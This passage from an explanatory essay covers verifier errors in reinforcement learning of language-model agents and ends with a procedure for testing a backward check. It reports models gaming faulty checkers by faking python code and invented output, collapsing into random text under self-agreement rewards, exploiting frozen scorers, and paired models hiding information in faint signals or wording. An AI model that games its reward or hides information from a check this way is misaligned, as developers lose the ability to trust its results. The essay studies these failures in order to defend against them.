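The good check in the first example has a $J$ of 0.6, and the weak one has a $J$ of 0.05. Ignoring differences in $\sigma$, a model would learn about twelve times more slowly from the weak check. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that when a noisy verifier's feedback still carries some information, the noise can mainly affect the speed of learning.

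Mistakes have a different effect when a policy can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

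A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, so rewarding that word merely stopped the model from improving once every answer passed. Rewarding "python" did more harm because the model learned to write imitation code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model showed the rewarded behavior at the start and whether that behavior tended to accompany right answers.

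A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained model's final accuracy. In another experiment, one checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and a second accepted them on only one side. The second checker made fewer errors at the start, but the model trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because the reward consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction.

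False alarms did less damage. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model may be unable to work around a false alarm that covers a whole type of task. For example, if a backward check always flags "wait", a household agent may never learn to wait for the soup to heat.

None of these experiments used a backward check. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. Still, the main risk should also apply to backward checks, because a policy can repeat an easily recognized action to earn reward, just as it can repeat the word "python".

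### When agreement becomes the reward

The closest evidence comes from training that rewards a model only for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter math model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

Rewarding the model when its answers agreed worked well at first. On two training sets, the model improved about as much as one trained with the real answers. On a third, harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained with real answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse. The agreement reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximized the reward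 because identical answers always agree.

Later work found the same pattern more widely. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, all of which first raised performance and later lowered it. They explain this as *sharpening*, in which training makes the model more certain of what it already tended to believe. This helps if the belief is right and does harm if it is wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, trained specifically for math, remained stable under long training with majority votes.

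Encouraging the model to try more varied answers doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike doesn't change how those answers rank by probability. It can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't move that answer ahead of a more probable wrong one.

Average accuracy can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed the same or rose. A household agent might similarly become more reliable at heating soup but forget how to wash a plate.

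However, a wrong majority doesn't always produce wrong rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The wrong answers were so varied that few matched the wrong majority, so most correctly received 0. A backward check would probably benefit less from this variety, because with four possible actions even a random guess matches a quarter of the time. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which examines when majority votes can replace real verification, describes it as unsettled when training on such votes works.

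A backward check has an advantage over majority voting if it uses observed outcomes, which the model didn't produce. He et al. also found that a model could keep improving without collapse when it checked its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. This supports using backward questions where they are easier, such as over a single observed step.

### Passing the test with hidden information

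If both directions learn together, they can also find a way to pass that has little to do with the task. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of image models. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair when the reconstructed photograph matched the original:

$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

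Here $x$ is the photograph, $F$ makes the map, $G$ reconstructs the photograph, and a smaller difference is better. The reconstructions were suspiciously good. In one case, $G$ perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain gray on the map.

The first model had encoded the dots in variations too faint for a person to see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. The second model appeared to be learning to use these faint variations, because as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph.

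Actions with the same effect provide a useful test for inverse models, which infer an action from its effect. Pushing a dish against a shut door has the same effect as waiting, so a model that can always tell the two apart must be using some other information.

A forward model could hide the action in the wording of its prediction. It could learn to write "the dish is inside" after one action and "inside is the dish" after another, and an inverse model trained with it could learn to identify the action from the word order. No experiment discussed here has found language models doing this in a backward check, but similar round trips are in use. DuPO (He and colleagues) rewards a model for recovering its original input from its own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of Claude explains an internal activation in words and a second copy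 tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation.

Rewording the outcome before asking the backward question should remove simple codes in its wording. A stricter option is to reduce the outcome to a plain list of objects and attributes. In related work, Gupta and Joshi studied a policy trained on scores from a model that rates reasoning steps. They report that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the policy's answers.

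### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to measure how often the backward check flags wrong estimates and how often it flags right ones. A developer can take logged transitions, alter some so that the right verdict is known, and count the flags. The main difficulty is getting enough examples. With 100 wrong and 100 right estimates, measured rates of 70% and 10% have margins of error of about 9 and 6 points. If 20% of estimates are wrong before filtering, wrong ones could make up about 5% to 10% of those left afterward.

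A tester who plants errors may also not think of the ones the model is prone to make. It helps to add the forward model's own failures, which are the logged cases where its prediction differs from the observed outcome. If a check flags 70% of planted errors but only 35% of the model's own, the forward and backward reasoning probably share mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no labels. They pair each claim with its opposite and ask a model about each separately. A model that accepts both "the door was open" and "the door was shut" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they have both accepted the same false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in text answers on three datasets. It misses errors that are consistent across a pair, such as when the soup is cold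 but a model accepts "the soup is hot" and rejects "the soup is cold".

**Allowing "cannot tell"** should reduce false alarms when several actions fit the outcome. Suppose that in the first example the checker instead answers "cannot tell" for five of the eight right scores and two of the 14 wrong scores it had flagged, and the system keeps those scores. The share of wrong scores among those kept rises from 7.7% to 9.4%, but the system loses three right scores instead of eight. The evidence for this option is indirect. Gupta and Joshi describe a math checker so imprecise that using it to exclude answers hurt training, while using it to adjust each answer's weight helped.

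A separate checker takes extra computation, and a model from a different family may still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between one type of probe's errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

By the formula, if both models have an error rate of 10%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the new checker has an error rate of 15%, shared errors are 4.3%, slightly more than before the switch. Accuracy should therefore come before model family when choosing a checker. The inverse model in *World Action Verifier* is separated from the forward model in a different way, because it does a different task. Liu and colleagues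 warn that the more common approach, using a forward model's own uncertainty, is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a check matters most.

A developer can save computation by calling the second checker only for steps that the first one flags. Gupta and Joshi report that one math system did this with a small model and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy, while each training step took 6% longer. This can restore correct estimates that the first checker flagged by mistake, but it can't find wrong ones that the first checker passed.

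Hiding the action history takes almost no effort, and it made a large difference for the vision-language agent that Liu and colleagues trained. It isn't enough when the outcome is a prediction, because the forward model was given the action, and the prediction's wording may contain traces of it.

Known outcomes are the most dependable source of correction and the hardest to get. CoREn used recorded successes and failures to decide how much weight to give its check. For training, Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was mostly enough when the fault had only stopped progress, but they needed it every second step when the fault had caused a collapse.

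Even a few known outcomes can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their problems, for which they had real answers, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on other tests. They also avoided the collapse by setting the majority answers before training and not updating them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports more stable training when the reward doesn't come from the current policy.

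Freezing an inverse model may not give the same protection as storing an answer, because the frozen model's output still depends on what the policy writes, and the policy can learn to write outputs that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted for 150 steps.

Giving the check a small weight in the reward limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting it, but also limits the check's benefit. The experiments with the vision-language agent showed that the right weight depends on the task. If there is no budget to test several weights, it is safer to use the check as a filter and leave it out of the reward.

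### A test to run first

The following procedure needs a log of real transitions and a language model, but no training.

1. Choose at least 100 logged transitions with correct reward estimates. Include failed actions, waiting, and pairs of actions with the same effect.
2. Collect at least 100 wrong estimates. Make about half by planting errors, such as an invented effect or a missing precondition. Take the rest from cases in which the forward model's prediction didn't match the log.
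3. Ask the backward question in a new conversation, without the action history or the original estimate. Offer a fixed list of actions together with "none of these" and "cannot tell". Use predicted outcomes if the final system will use them.
4. Calculate the false-alarm rate, and calculate the detection rate separately for planted errors and the model's own. Use the second detection rate in the filter formula.
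5. Repeat the test with reworded outcomes, and then with outcomes taken from unrelated transitions. Rewording should change little. With unrelated outcomes, the model should rarely recover the original action. If it still does, or if it can distinguish actions with identical effects, look for a leak.
6. Compare the wrong estimates removed with the right ones lost, and decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. If the two rates are about equal, don't use the check.
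7. If the check will be part of a training reward, repeat the test on the policy's new outputs every few hundred steps. Stop training if the check's reward keeps rising while real task success falls.
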